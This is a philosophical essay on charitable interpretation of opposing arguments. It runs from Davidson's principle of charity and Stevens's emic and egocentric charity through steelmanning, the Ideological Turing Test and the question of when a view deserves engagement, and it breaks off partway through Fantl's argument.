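# Understanding opposing views before judging them: charitable interpretation in contested debates

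## What charitable interpretation asks of a reader

Charitable interpretation means looking for what is reasonable in a view one rejects before deciding whether the view is wrong. Philosophers of language study it as a condition for understanding anyone. Argumentation theorists, who study how people give and assess reasons, treat it as a norm of debate. Katharina Stevens, in *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, finds that almost every critical thinking textbook covers this norm, usually in about half a page.

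The idea is much older than either discipline. In the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, Rabbi Meir considers a man who vows to donate the value of his leg, although the law sets no price on a leg. He argues that people do not speak for nothing, so one must read the vow as promising some real sum.

### One remark, four readings

A parent says, "I don't trust the new vaccine, it was rushed." The parent is the arguer, the person who gives an argument. The interpreter is the person who has to work out what the remark means, and she can do at least four things with it.

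When a parent mentions one fact about one vaccine, an interpreter may mistake the parent for an opponent of vaccination and answer with the history of smallpox. Everything she says about smallpox may be true, but it doesn't address the parent's remark. This is a straw man, a distorted, weaker version of someone's argument that is attacked in place of the real one.

The interpreter can also take the words literally, to mean that the parent distrusts this vaccine because the developers finished it faster than usual. On this reading the argument is poor, because speed alone does not show that anyone skipped a check. The developers may have run stages at the same time that they normally run one after another. The interpreter has not distorted the parent's words, but she has stopped at the first meaning that occurred to her.

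Or she can try to find out why the argument looks strong to this particular parent. Suppose she asks and learns that a doctor once assured the parent that a drug was safe, but regulators withdrew it some years later. The parent concluded that harms surface late and that officials are the last to admit them. Given that experience, "rushed" is a serious reason, because the parent expects problems to appear during the time the developers saved. Stevens calls this emic charity, which means seeking the reading that shows why an argument looks strong to the person making it. The word "emic" comes from linguistics and anthropology, where an emic description shows how a practice makes sense to the people who engage in it.

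Finally, suppose the interpreter works on drug trials and asks what would make *her* wary of a fast programme. She would worry about sample size, because a side effect that strikes one child in 50,000 would most likely not appear even once in a trial of 3,000 children. So she takes the parent to mean that the trial was too small to catch rare harms. This is egocentric charity, which means seeking the reading that makes an argument strong by the interpreter's own standards. The resulting argument is good, perhaps better than the parent's, but the parent never mentioned rare harms and may not recognise the point. If the interpreter then replies with safety data from a million later doses, she answers her own concern but not the parent's worry about what officials admit.

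Stevens thinks each of these two kinds of charity does harm when practised alone. She recommends combining them in what she calls complex charity, for example by starting with emic charity and then using egocentric charity within the limits of what the reader learned from the first step.

Both kinds fall under the principle of charity in argument, the norm that readers should take an unclear argument to give stronger rather than weaker reasons, where its wording and context allow. The norm applies when readers decide whether "rushed" means fast or careless, which unstated premise connects the speed to the distrust, and whether the remark is an argument at all or a frightened person's way of saying that she is frightened. Stevens reserves the word "charity" for cases where the interpreter has to resist her first impression. We fill most gaps in ordinary talk without noticing, and she agrees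 with the argumentation theorist Fabio Paglieri that we do this to save effort, not out of charity.

Because of the proviso about wording and context, a charitable reader cannot take the parent's remark as praise for an efficient laboratory. A further condition is good faith, which means taking part in an argument to exchange and assess reasons, not merely to win, deceive or disrupt. An interpreter who knows that a speaker means to deceive has no reasons to recover, and Stevens, following the philosopher Trudy Govier, regards charity towards such a speaker as a mistake.

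### Charity as a condition of understanding

Neil Wilson introduced the phrase "principle of charity" in a 1959 article, in a discussion of how proper names refer. He imagined a man, Charles, who says that somebody he calls Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a Latin construction), and was married to Boadicea. Wilson's rule is to choose the individual who makes the largest number of these statements true. Julius Caesar makes four of them true, and Boadicea's actual husband makes one true, so Charles means Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage. Even in this first version, charity allows for a speaker to be mistaken. The interpreter can identify the mistake only because the other four statements establish whom Charles is talking about.

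Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, cited Wilson in a footnote and applied a similar idea to whole languages. He imagined a linguist who has no dictionary or bilingual helper and must translate from the speakers' behaviour alone. If she reports that the speakers accept sentences of the form "p and not p", Quine treats the report as evidence against her translation. She identifies a word for "not" by finding the expression that turns sentences people accept into sentences they reject, and a word for "and" by finding the one that forms compounds people accept exactly when they accept both halves. If people accept "p and not p", at least one of these expressions has failed its test, and she has mistranslated it.

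Quine observed that we also interpret speakers of our own language charitably. When someone answers a question with "Yes and no", we assume that the question had two senses and that the speaker is affirming it in one and denying it in the other. He explained that an interlocutor's "silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation".

Donald Davidson, who took up Quine's thought experiment in the 1970s, explained why an interpreter has no choice but to be charitable. Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on what the sentence means and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. If Kurt, a German speaker, assents to "Es regnet" during a downpour, he might believe that it is raining and be saying so, or he might have the bizarre belief that the sun is shining and be saying that instead. His assent fits both accounts, and the interpreter would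 need to know either what the sentence means or what Kurt believes to work out the other.

Davidson broke the circle by holding one of the unknowns fixed. The interpreter assumes that Kurt is mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards, about the weather in front of him. She then watches when he assents, and arrives at a generalisation:

*At any time t, Kurt holds "Es regnet" true if and only if rain is falling near him at t.*

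Enough such cases, from Kurt and other German speakers, support a statement about the language: "Es regnet", spoken by anyone at t, is true if and only if rain is falling near the speaker at t. She treats both statements as provisional, since later observations can overturn them. Once she is reasonably sure of the meaning, she can also recognise when Kurt is wrong. If he hears a neighbour's sprinkler against the window and says "Es regnet", she has grounds to say he is mistaken and can explain why.

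The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charitable interpretation into two assumptions: that the speaker reasons logically, and that he believes what the interpreter would believe in his place. It calls the name "charity" somewhat misleading, because neither assumption expresses goodwill. An interpreter who could find no consistency in a speaker's behaviour would have nothing to interpret.

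Critics have replied that people do reason badly. Marcin Lewiński, in *The Paradox of Charity* (2012), recounts how Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett, among others, argued against the principle using Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's experiments, which exposed systematic errors in everyday inference. A rule of making speakers right as often as possible seems to hide such errors. Davidson had anticipated this objection. He wrote that the purpose of his method "is to make meaningful disagreement possible", and an interpreter can recognise an error only against a large stock of shared belief. This seems a sufficient answer, as long as one reads "as often as plausibly possible" with the stress on "plausibly".

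Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, from 1973, deals with the difficulty more directly. The interpreter assumes that a speaker's beliefs and desires connect with one another and with the world in an intelligible way. She therefore attributes to the speaker the beliefs she would have had in the same circumstances, whether or not they are true. If a farmer who knows no astronomy says that the sun travels round the earth, she accepts that he is mistaken, since anyone with his evidence might make the same mistake. She does not look for some sense in which the sentence is true, as an interpreter determined to make him right would. Of the principles in this older literature, Grandy's comes closest to emic charity, but emic charity requires the interpreter to learn how the arguer sees things, rather than rely on imagining herself in the arguer's position.

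### Why this does not settle how to debate

Davidson's claim that nobody can understand other people without charity does not imply that we must be charitable to our opponents' arguments. In the case of the vaccine remark, all four interpreters have already met his requirement. Each takes "vaccine" to mean vaccine and credits the parent with knowing that children receive vaccines, that this one is recent and that making one takes time. This is as true of the interpreter who answers with smallpox as of the one who asks about the withdrawn drug. A speaker can be right in most matters, as Davidson's method requires, and still be wrong about the one in dispute or argue badly about it.

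Lewiński distinguishes the two principles by when they apply. An interpreter uses Davidson's principle to reach basic understanding. The debating norm applies only afterwards, when both parties know the language perfectly well and one of them has used it vaguely or left something out. The consequences of neglecting charity also differ. Govier, whom Lewiński quotes, observed that an interpreter who neglects it in a debate still understands the words, and at worst does something unfair, imprudent or wasteful.

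Stevens adds that Davidson's interpreter can rely on her own view of the weather because nobody is disputing it, but two people arguing about a vaccine cannot take the facts about it for granted. Someone interpreting an argument must also criticise it, which she could not do if she assumed the arguer was right.

The two principles are harder to separate than this suggests. Davidson held that people have to interpret each other even when they share a language, and what this parent means by "rushed" is an open question of that kind. But even here, his method does not favour the stronger argument. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Davidson's interpreter looks for the most coherent account of what the speaker believes, and attributes false beliefs where they fit that account better. Suppose the parent has refused every vaccine, old and new, for ten years. The most coherent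 account may then be that speed has little to do with the refusal and that the remark is an afterthought. In that case, the most likely meaning is not the strongest argument. A norm of preferring the stronger argument, even within the limits of wording and context, therefore needs a justification that the philosophy of language does not supply.

### From Scriven's textbook to the steel man

Michael Scriven gave the debating norm its classic form in 1976. He wrote that a critic should try to make "the best, rather than the worst, possible interpretation" of the material, even where strict grammar would let her refute the writer. He thought this was fairer and also more practical, because an arguer whose careless wording is refuted can change it slightly and carry on. Scriven did not want critics to excuse writers entirely by assuming that they could not have meant something simply because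 it was false. But he did allow critics to reformulate an argument a little, and it is hard to say how much is too much. Ralph Johnson objected in 1981 that this "is not charity; it is welfare", because a critic who follows Scriven's advice ends up constructing the argument herself.

Scriven's rule is aimed at several related bad habits, including the straw man. The Oxford English Dictionary traces the term "straw man" to the political theorist L. T. Hobhouse in 1896, according to the *steel man* entry in Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words. In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), Scott Aikin and John Casey distinguish the textbook straw man from two related forms. In their example of a straw man, one philosopher reports that many people want to amend the system of job interviews at a professional conference, and a colleague replies that abandoning it completely would be undesirable.

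A weak man is a real but poor argument for a position, attacked as if it were the best one. Suppose someone recommends local food because it needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, supports nearby farmers and saves fuel in transport. A critic shows that the fuel savings are tiny and declares the movement ludicrous. A weak man is harder to spot than a straw man because the critic may have quoted his opponent accurately.

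In a hollow man argument, the speaker invents a silly view and attributes it to a vague "some people". Aikin and Casey take their example from a 2012 newspaper column in which Peggy Noonan attributed a crude speech about women to "some left-wing men" without identifying anyone who had made it.

On their account, none of these moves is always a fallacy. A music teacher who tells a pupil that her playing sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating, but the exaggeration helps the pupil hear the fault. Such a distortion becomes a fallacy when a speaker uses it to close the discussion early and to suggest that the other side is not worth arguing with.

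Johnson objected to critics who construct arguments for their opponents, but a later group of writers did so deliberately. In 2008 Steven Kaas, who blogged as Black Belt Bayesian, wrote that people who want to be on the right side of a dispute will refute their opponents' arguments, while people who want to produce truth will repair those arguments first. Kaas added that one has to fight the opposing creature and then "the most horrible thing that can be constructed from its corpse". Zack Davis quotes the remark in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024) and points out that Kaas did not use the word "steelmanning".

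The term "steel man" took a few more years to gain its present sense. The earliest use that Word Spy records is a 2003 joke about a straw man so big and strong that it would soon turn into a steel one. In October 2011, a contributor to LessWrong, a forum devoted to better reasoning, published *Better Disagreement* under the name lukeprog. *Better Disagreement* took Paul Graham's ladder of ways to disagree, which runs from name-calling at the bottom to refuting the central point at the top, and added Kaas's remark as a higher rung. In a footnote, lukeprog noted that people sometimes used "steel man" for an improved version of an argument, harder to defeat than the original. Chana Messinger was writing about "steelmanning" by December 2012.

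Steelmanning is building and answering the strongest version of an opposing argument, even if nobody has stated it. For the vaccine, that argument might be that the trial was too small to detect rare harms, the disease is usually mild in children, and better safety data will exist in a year, so a family with a healthy child loses little by waiting. Some of these premises may be false, and answering the argument means finding out. The person steelmanning need not attribute the argument to the parent or anyone else, whereas in egocentric charity the interpreter presents the improved argument as what the parent meant.

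Aikin and Casey use "iron man" to mean presenting an argument as stronger than it is, and they count some cases as fallacies. For example, if a commentator tells an audience that the parent was "really" raising a point about sample size, a doctor who replied to what the parent actually said will unfairly look obtuse.

### The Ideological Turing Test

A person who builds a steel man judges its strength herself. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, proposed in a post at Econlib (2011) that the other side should judge it instead. He was answering Paul Krugman, who had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. Caplan doubted the claim but liked that it could be tested. His proposal, the Ideological Turing Test, adapts the original Turing Test, in which a judge converses with a human and a machine and tries to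 tell which is which. In Caplan's version, a person tries to state an opposing view so that its holders accept the statement as their own.

Caplan proposed joining a chat room with five liberals who hold doctorates in social science, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would then do the same among five libertarians. A reader who guessed blindly would pick the impostor one time in six, so a vote near that level would mean that the impostor had passed as a member of the group. Caplan added that a fair contest compares intellectuals with intellectuals, entertainers with entertainers, and people from the same field with one another. He offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

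A reader of the post objected that Caplan had made Krugman's statement bolder than Krugman intended by cutting the words "In my experience with these things" from the front. The complaint is minor, but it concerns the skill Caplan wanted to test.

A good steel man can fail this test. If the interpreter posed as a hesitant parent and talked about sample sizes, real hesitant parents might well pick her out as the impostor, but she could pass by telling the story of the withdrawn drug. Davis says the test measures how well someone can model another person's picture of the world, and that he is usually more interested in the world itself. Other writers on the same forum rank modelling another person's picture above understanding the world directly.

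### Agreement, politeness and neutrality

A reader can follow each of these practices and still reject the view outright. The interpreter who hears about the withdrawn drug may understand the parent completely, conclude that one bad drug is weak evidence against this vaccine, and have her own child vaccinated. As Govier wrote, "We do not have to agree to understand." People who argue consider their own beliefs and arguments sound, she noted, and the interpreter may or may not share that opinion.

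Charity is also distinct from politeness. A doctor can be courteous to the parent while answering a straw man, or can state the parent's argument accurately and then rebut it rudely. Graham's ladder places complaints about an author's tone only two rungs above name-calling. Stevens observes that even hostile opinion pieces often offer a "charitable" reading of a politician's words before turning to sharp criticism.

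Charitable interpretation also differs from neutrality. Caplan meant his test for committed partisans, and an interpreter with firm opinions about vaccines can apply the principle of charity without giving up those opinions. The principle doesn't guarantee neutral treatment of the people in a dispute, either. Lewiński's paradox of charity is that a generous reading of one party easily becomes an ungenerous reading of the other. When a parent and a doctor are arguing, the more sense an onlooker finds in the parent's remark, the more the doctor's objection looks like a misunderstanding.

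## Why understand a view before judging it

Working out what an opponent means takes time and attention, which people in the middle of an argument have a motive to save. Someone who follows the principle of charity also improves the chances of the argument she is trying to criticise, which is why Stevens thinks the principle needs a justification. Its defenders have appealed to the interpreter's interest in winning, her interest in the truth, and what she owes the other person.

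The interpreter could ask the arguer to explain. But the arguer may be unable to put the point any better, or may still be working out her reasons, as Stevens (2021) observes in *Charity for Moral Reasons?* An interpreter who has jumped to a conclusion may not realise she needs to ask, and on social media or in a formal meeting she may not get the chance.

### Scriven's appeal to the critic's own interest

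Scriven's practical point is that an arguer can slightly reword a careless argument and carry on. This gives a critic who wants to win a reason to answer the stronger version at the start, since one refutation is then enough. If an interpreter tells the hesitant parent that speed alone proves nothing, the parent may reply, "I meant that nobody has watched these children for long enough," and the interpreter's first answer does not address that argument.

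Scriven's argument is weakest in assuming that the arguer will make the repair. Stevens notes that a critic has this reason for charity only if the arguer is likely to notice that a stronger version exists. A tongue-tied parent may fall silent, and an absent parent cannot reply at all. In *A New Approach to Charity*, Govier (1987) adds that when the arguer is absent, a critic who wants to win over her own audience may do best to take an unsympathetic reading and dismiss it quickly. Scriven's argument thus gives critics a reason to be careful with articulate opponents but little reason to be careful with people who express themselves badly, whom critics most easily misread.

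A defender of Scriven could answer that someone else will repair a weak argument. Thousands of people argue about vaccines, and a columnist who refutes a clumsy objection may well get a better one in a reader's letter. That is true of long public disputes, but it is a reason to look for the strongest opposing argument, whoever holds it. The columnist can do that without finding out what this parent meant.

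### Reasons that arrive badly put

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave three reasons for hearing opinions that most people reject. Such an opinion may be true. If it is mistaken, it may still contain part of the truth that the prevailing opinion lacks. Even if the prevailing opinion is entirely right, people who never hear it seriously challenged come to hold it as a prejudice, with little understanding of its grounds. Mill thought that someone who does not know the other side's reasons has no basis for preferring his own opinion. He also thought that people need to hear those reasons from someone who believes them and defends them in earnest, not just from teachers who reject them.

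Mill was defending free discussion, but a person can let an opponent speak and still misunderstand everything he says. Mill's conclusion supports charitable reading only if we add some claims about how people express and interpret reasons. The full argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People who argue want to find the reasons that bear on the truth of the matter.
2. Good reasons often arrive badly put.
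3. Readers tend to choose the weaker reading of an argument whose conclusion they reject.
4. A deliberate effort to find a stronger reading recovers some of the reasons that readers would otherwise miss.
5. The recovered reasons are worth the effort.

Therefore people who argue should make the effort.

We need evidence to know how often good reasons are badly worded, how readers treat conclusions they dislike, and how often the effort to understand succeeds. Whether the gain is worth the effort is partly an empirical question too, but it also depends on how much someone cares about the answer. The claim about what people want is true of only some arguers. As Stevens says, an arguer who cares more about victory than about truth does not have this reason for charity.

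There is considerable evidence of biased reading, for which Stevens relies on the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. We know less about how much good reasoning lies behind poor wording. Jacquette (1996) considered enthymemes, arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. He held that charity towards them is justified only if the people who make them can usually give good arguments and usually intend to. This condition probably holds for papers in a research seminar but may not hold in an anonymous comment thread.

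In *Why Be Charitable?*, Jonathan Adler explained how reading an argument in a stronger form might bring a critic closer to the truth. He complained that Scriven and Johnson had defended charity as fairness or good tactics, although inquiry aims at truth. He borrowed from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who held that scientists learn most from severe tests, which a hypothesis would probably fail if it were false. An objection to a badly stated argument may expose only a fault in how it was stated. If the critic states the argument as strongly as she can and her objection still succeeds, she is more likely to have found a fault in the reasoning itself.

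Govier replied in *On Adler On Charity* that this description hides the problem of interpretation. Adler wrote as if there were a single argument that one could state more weakly or more strongly, but a critic can extract several different arguments from the same text, depending on what she adds, what she leaves out and how she understands the main terms. If she improves the premises, she is no longer testing whether the conclusion follows from the ones the arguer gave. Govier called Adler's version "strong charity" because it requires the critic to get the best argument she can out of the text. Govier defended a moderate principle, under which the critic chooses the most plausible reading when the wording, the context and other evidence support several readings equally.

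Govier also doubted that people usually examine an argument to find out whether its conclusion is true. For a critic who wants to know the truth about nuclear arms, studying Smith's views on them is inefficient, unless Smith is somebody special. She would do better to collect everything she knows for and against the conclusion.

This is a good objection when Smith knows nothing that the critic does not, but the parent in the vaccine example knew things the interpreter did not. An interpreter who works on drug trials could have thought of the sample-size problem herself, but only the parent could tell her about the withdrawn drug and the doctor who had vouched for it. Someone looking for the truth therefore has a reason to find out what the other person actually thinks, as well as to build better arguments of her own. Govier later moved some way towards Adler. In an introduction added to her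 1987 chapter, she wrote that she should have given more attention to truth as a basis for charity, although she still wanted the principle to be moderate.

The claim that the recovered reasons are worth the effort is harder to defend, and Adler himself gave part of the case against it. He accepted that inquirers must refuse to consider views with very little initial plausibility, or inquiry would be "swamped". Johnson, whom Stevens quotes, thought nobody could expect critics to put much effort into the sloppy work of a "loose reasoner".

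If, hypothetically, one muddled argument in twenty contains a reason the reader lacked, and each argument takes ten minutes to sort out, she will spend more than three hours on average finding each useful reason. A health official planning a vaccination campaign might consider that time well spent, since a single misunderstood worry could keep thousands of families away, but someone idly reading the comments under a news story would not. The epistemic argument is therefore sound for people who have reason to expect the search to be worthwhile, but it cannot establish a general duty. Adler seems to have accepted this, because he expected the principle to apply less widely in everyday life, where people have other demands on their time and truth matters less than in science.

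### What arguers owe one another

Govier looked for the basis of charity in the activity of arguing. She started from the philosopher H. P. Grice's principle that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of their conversation requires, and she extended it to listeners. On her account, people argue to exchange reasons and correct their beliefs in light of them, so a listener should presume that an arguer believes her claim, is trying to support it well and is open to criticism. If the words allow both a sensible and a foolish reading, the listener should take the sensible one. The presumption holds until the listener has evidence against it. Govier saw no reason to extend even moderate charity to a twenty-second television advertisement. *Charity Principles in Philosophical Argumentation* (2025) similarly treats principles of charity as practical rules for interpreting arguments,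 not merely as moral or epistemic ones.

Govier did not think that ethics could supply a general justification for charitable interpretation. Her counterexample was a column on the boycott of the 1984 Olympics, in which William Gold wrote that existing nuclear weapons "will not disappear". He may have meant that they would never disappear, or only that they would last another ten or twenty years. A reader might accept the modest claim because it is plausible and then come to believe the extreme one. Gold had perhaps 100,000 readers. Govier concluded that a critic who also had a substantial audience would have an ethical obligation to point out the ambiguity, but no obligation to resolve it in Gold's favour.

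The example shows that a critic owes something to Gold's readers as well as to Gold. It does not show that she owes Gold nothing, and Stevens turned Govier's account of arguing into a moral argument:

1. Anyone who argues with another person presents herself as exchanging reasons with an equal.
2. The other person relies on this and gives her reasons a serious hearing.
3. Words convey reasons imperfectly, so anyone who is really exchanging reasons makes some effort to work out what the other person's reasons are.
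4. Someone who argues without making this effort benefits from the other person's seriousness and does not return it.
5. To do this is deceptive, and it treats the other person as less than an equal.

Therefore anyone who argues has a duty to make the effort.

In 2021 Stevens called the wrong a humiliation, and she has since described it as free-riding, like travelling without a ticket while the other passengers pay.

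Stevens also asks more of the interpreter than Govier does. Govier asks the interpreter to presume that the arguer is *trying* to give good reasons, while Stevens adds the presumption that the arguer *has* reasons, at least given how the arguer sees the world, and that this way of seeing it has some merit.

One can object that a person who answers the first meaning that occurs to her is not pretending to argue, so it is hard to see whom she deceives. Stevens herself, in criticising Govier, says that reading in the way that comes naturally is compatible with sincere participation. The charge of deception fits someone who refuses to make an effort much better than someone who never thought she needed to.

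For the second kind of reader, Stevens's argument from harm is more convincing. Citing research by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, she concludes that people feel like valued members of a community when others invite them to argue and sincerely try to understand their reasons. A person who discovers that nobody tried may feel slighted, whatever the others intended, and may also lose influence over a decision that affects her. Stevens compares this to letting someone raise her hand in a vote and then not counting it.

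Stevens responds directly to Johnson's complaint about sloppy arguments. She argues that everyone is owed equal respect, even though people differ greatly in how well they can express themselves, often through no fault of their own. But she agrees with Johnson about skilled speakers who don't bother to be clear and internet trolls who are sloppy on purpose.

### A duty that other reasons can outweigh

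Stevens describes the duty to interpret charitably as *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts for something but stronger reasons can override it. She derives it from broader duties not to humiliate or harm people, and in some situations those same duties weigh against charity. If a speaker spreads dangerous propaganda to listeners who are easy to mislead, a charitable reading may harm those listeners. If someone with a plausible complaint of discrimination has to deliberate with the people she accuses, she may end up helping them develop arguments that assume her inferiority.

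In *Interpretation under Oppression*, Flowerree raises a similar worry about how people interpret one another's conduct. She traces the moral case for charity to Thomas Aquinas, who thought it worse to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go, so he advised people judging someone's character to interpret doubtful matters for the best. Flowerree argues that when one group holds power over another, this policy can be unjust to third parties. For example, if an employee reports that her manager belittles her, a colleague who charitably assumes that he meant well is being unfair to her.

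The free-riding argument also applies only to people who have chosen to argue or have a separate duty to. Someone who declines an argument takes nothing from the other person. Stevens adds this condition partly because trolls demand charity from people who never wanted the discussion.

How much effort an arguer owes to interpreting her opponent charitably depends on the kind of conversation. Lewiński holds that in a contest of opinions each side is responsible for its own case, and that the contest exposes bad arguments because both sides are trying to win. A debater who improves her opponent's case weakens this process, so he asks only that she avoid implausible readings. Stevens largely accepts this for contests between well-matched opponents who care somewhat more about the truth than about winning. In such contests, a debater who attacks hard still treats her opponent as an equal. If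 one side is much more fluent, or if one side's manners require deference, the result starts to reflect skill and status, and the contest no longer protects the less practised arguer.

People owe each other more in a deliberation, where they try to gather all the relevant reasons and decide together. For example, if a member of a parent-teacher committee deciding on a school's health policy brushes aside a muddled remark, she implies that the speaker had nothing to contribute.

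An arguer cannot avoid the duty of charity by saying she prefers a contest, because she helps determine what kind of conversation it is. When a professor attacks a doctoral candidate's talk, the candidate may not dare to ask for a gentler discussion, but the professor could easily have started one. Stevens holds people responsible in proportion to their power to shape the conversation. Before the conversation settles into one form, the arguer should consider the reasons for charity in choosing that form. Afterwards, she should put in the effort it requires.

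### The public's interest

Public arguments affect people who take no part in them, and Messina (2022), in *Ethics in Conversation*, bases a case for rational engagement partly on what the public gains from it. He is responding to the political theorist Teresa Bejan, who defends a minimal standard called mere civility, under which people must keep to the local customs that hold their society together but may otherwise be as scornful of one another as they like. Messina accepts this standard for deciding whom to tolerate in a discussion, but he thinks speakers should expect more of themselves. He argues that on matters of public importance, they normally have reason to limit themselves to speech that engages rationally with what others have said.

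Messina takes the standard from Mill's account of the "real morality" of public discussion. Mill honoured people who calmly see and honestly state what their opponents believe, without exaggerating what discredits them or holding back what favours them. Messina points out that the standard does not require steelmanning, because it concerns the arguments people have actually given.

Part of Messina's argument is that people ought to follow conversational norms that are likely to help them find better solutions to public problems, and that rational engagement will help. He supports the second premise, which is empirical, with an experiment in which Katherine Phillips and her colleagues asked groups to identify the culprit in a murder mystery. Groups that included outsiders succeeded 75% of the time, compared with about half the time for groups of people who knew one another, although the members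 of groups with outsiders enjoyed the task less and felt less sure of themselves. The result is a good reason to let outsiders into a discussion, but it is only indirect evidence for Messina's norm, because the groups differed in who belonged to them and the experiment did not compare charitable with uncharitable readers. Messina grants that the empirical premise could be false.

Messina also thinks that ridicule is a poor tactic for people who are certain they are right. He tentatively suggests that misinformation persists because many people distrust experts and other elites, and that insults deepen this distrust. People who expect ridicule may hide their opinions, so nobody can respond to them. Incivility also tends to provoke more incivility, which people who use it may regret once they lose power.

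Critics reply that calls for civility have often served to silence people demanding their rights. Mill similarly observed that people denounce harsh language mainly when someone uses it against the prevailing opinion. Messina responds that people should apply the standard to themselves and not police others with it. In his view, those whose self-respect is under attack may fairly walk away, which gives everyone else a stronger reason to engage. His answer addresses the danger of exclusion but makes the norm less effective, since a standard that people apply only to themselves will mostly restrain those who were already conscientious.

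### Whether charity is optional

All of these arguments assume that an arguer can choose not to be charitable. In *Dialectic, Argumentation and the Principle of Charity*, Cuevas Alvear and Jiménez (2025) use Davidson's work to argue that charity is necessary for meaningful disagreement, not just one device among others. They concede to Lewiński that charity cannot settle which of two opposing claims an onlooker should accept. Their paper appears in a special issue of the philosophy journal *Topoi* on the principle of charity, introduced by Sultanescu, Abreu and Belleri (2025).

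The vaccine example supports them up to a point. Suppose the parent means by "rushed" that officials will be slow to admit harms that appear later, and the doctor replies that the developers completed every stage of testing. Both statements could be true, so the parent and doctor have not yet disagreed and need to understand each other better before there is a dispute to settle.

Cuevas Alvear and Jiménez also treat charity as a method that people apply throughout a discussion. They build on *The Dialectical Principle of Charity* (Pruś and Sikora, 2023), which sets out steps for arguers to follow to check that they understand each other and that bias has not misled them. Cuevas Alvear and Jiménez add a way of tracking changes during the exchange in the sentences people use, the claims those sentences express and the parts of those claims. A doctor who tracked the parent's use of "rushed"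 in this way would notice when it stopped referring to the laboratory and started referring to the ministry.

Another paper for *Topoi*, *Charity, Wholes and Fragments*, questions how far an interpreter should go in looking for a single coherent outlook. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, an index of philosophers' work, the search becomes doubtful when a person's mind and actions seriously conflict. A parent who distrusts the health ministry but gives her child every medicine it approves may have no settled view of officials.

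The claim that disagreement requires charity is most convincing if charity means interpreting the other person accurately. The doctor has to know what the parent is claiming before he can deny it, whether the claim is strong or weak. If the parent's words fit two meanings equally well and the doctor chooses the more reasonable one, he is doing more than disagreement requires.

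## Deciding whether a view is worth the effort

A reader usually has no duty to argue about a view she thinks is wrong, so she can choose how much effort to give it. She can engage fully, by finding the view's best defenders, working out their reasons and answering them. She can engage briefly, by asking one question or checking what specialists have written. Or she can decline to engage, as people do when they skip the opinion columns in a newspaper.

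Whether a view is worth a reader's effort depends on how likely it is to contain something true, and on what she or other people stand to lose if she misjudges it. It also depends on whether the person defending it is arguing in good faith, and on whether she can tell a sound argument on the subject from a merely clever one. It is easy to neglect this last question because being fooled by an argument feels much like learning from one.

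### A hundred unorthodox claims

Suppose a reader studies the cases for 100 unorthodox claims, of which 2 are true. She is a fairly good judge, so she accepts 90% of the true claims and only 10% of the false ones. On average, she adopts 1.8 true claims and 9.8 false ones, so about 16% of the claims she adopts are true. If 30 of the 100 claims were true, she would adopt an average of 27 true claims and 7 false ones, and about 79% of the claims she adopted would be true.

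| True claims in 100 | True cases that persuade her | False cases that persuade her | True claims adopted | False claims adopted | Correct conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 1.8 | 9.8 | 16% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 30 | 90% | 10% | 27 | 7 | 79% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 1.8 | 0.98 | 65% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 1.8 | 88.2 | 2% |

The odds that a conversion is correct equal the odds that a claim in the group is true, multiplied by the ratio of the rate at which true claims persuade the reader to the rate at which false ones do. This reader's ratio is nine to one, so at least one claim in ten must be true for her conversions to be right as often as they are wrong. Openness is worthwhile when she chooses from such a group, or when she knows the subject well enough to reject nearly all the false cases.

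All mistakes count equally in the table, but they are seldom equally bad. With only 2 true claims in 100, the reader still benefits overall if a true belief helps her more than about five and a half times as much as a false one harms her. The claim that a cheap and harmless exercise relieves back pain might meet that condition, but the claim that diabetics can stop taking insulin would not, since a single mistake could kill someone.

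### When false arguments persuade as well as true ones

The blogger Scott Alexander was in roughly the position described in the table's last row. In his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which he later reposted on Slate Star Codex, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and finding it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct too, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.

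Alexander escaped by reading other eccentric historians. Each seemed to have proved his theory, but the theories contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history, so he decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe. He calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness, after the psychologists' term for giving up when repeated efforts have failed. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, he reasons, then being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true, and he should keep the opinion he started with.

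Anyone can repeat his experiment by reading several incompatible theories in a field. A reader who finds each of them convincing has learned roughly how often false theories would persuade her.

Alexander applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks most people need it more widely, because otherwise any politician or swindler could talk them into anything. Doctors practise a version of it when they ignore an exciting new study until others have repeated and reviewed it. Although people who never developed this helplessness are more likely to fall for someone like Velikovsky, he admits that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

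### Fantl's case for dismissing an argument unrefuted

Alexander keeps his opinion because he cannot judge the argument against it. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends people who keep theirs because they know they are right. He calls someone open-minded towards an argument only if she is willing to lose confidence in her own view when, after time spent on the argument, every step seems compelling and she cannot find a flaw. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, summarises his 2018 book's argument that people sometimes should not be open-minded in this sense. In outline:

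1. A person can know that a controversial claim is true even when she faces an argument against it in which she can find no flaw.
2. If she knows that the claim is true, she also knows that the argument is misleading, because its conclusion is false.
3. When she knows something, she should do whatever that fact gives her a decisive reason to do. If she knows that a glass contains petrol, she should not drink from it.
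4. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to let it change her confidence.

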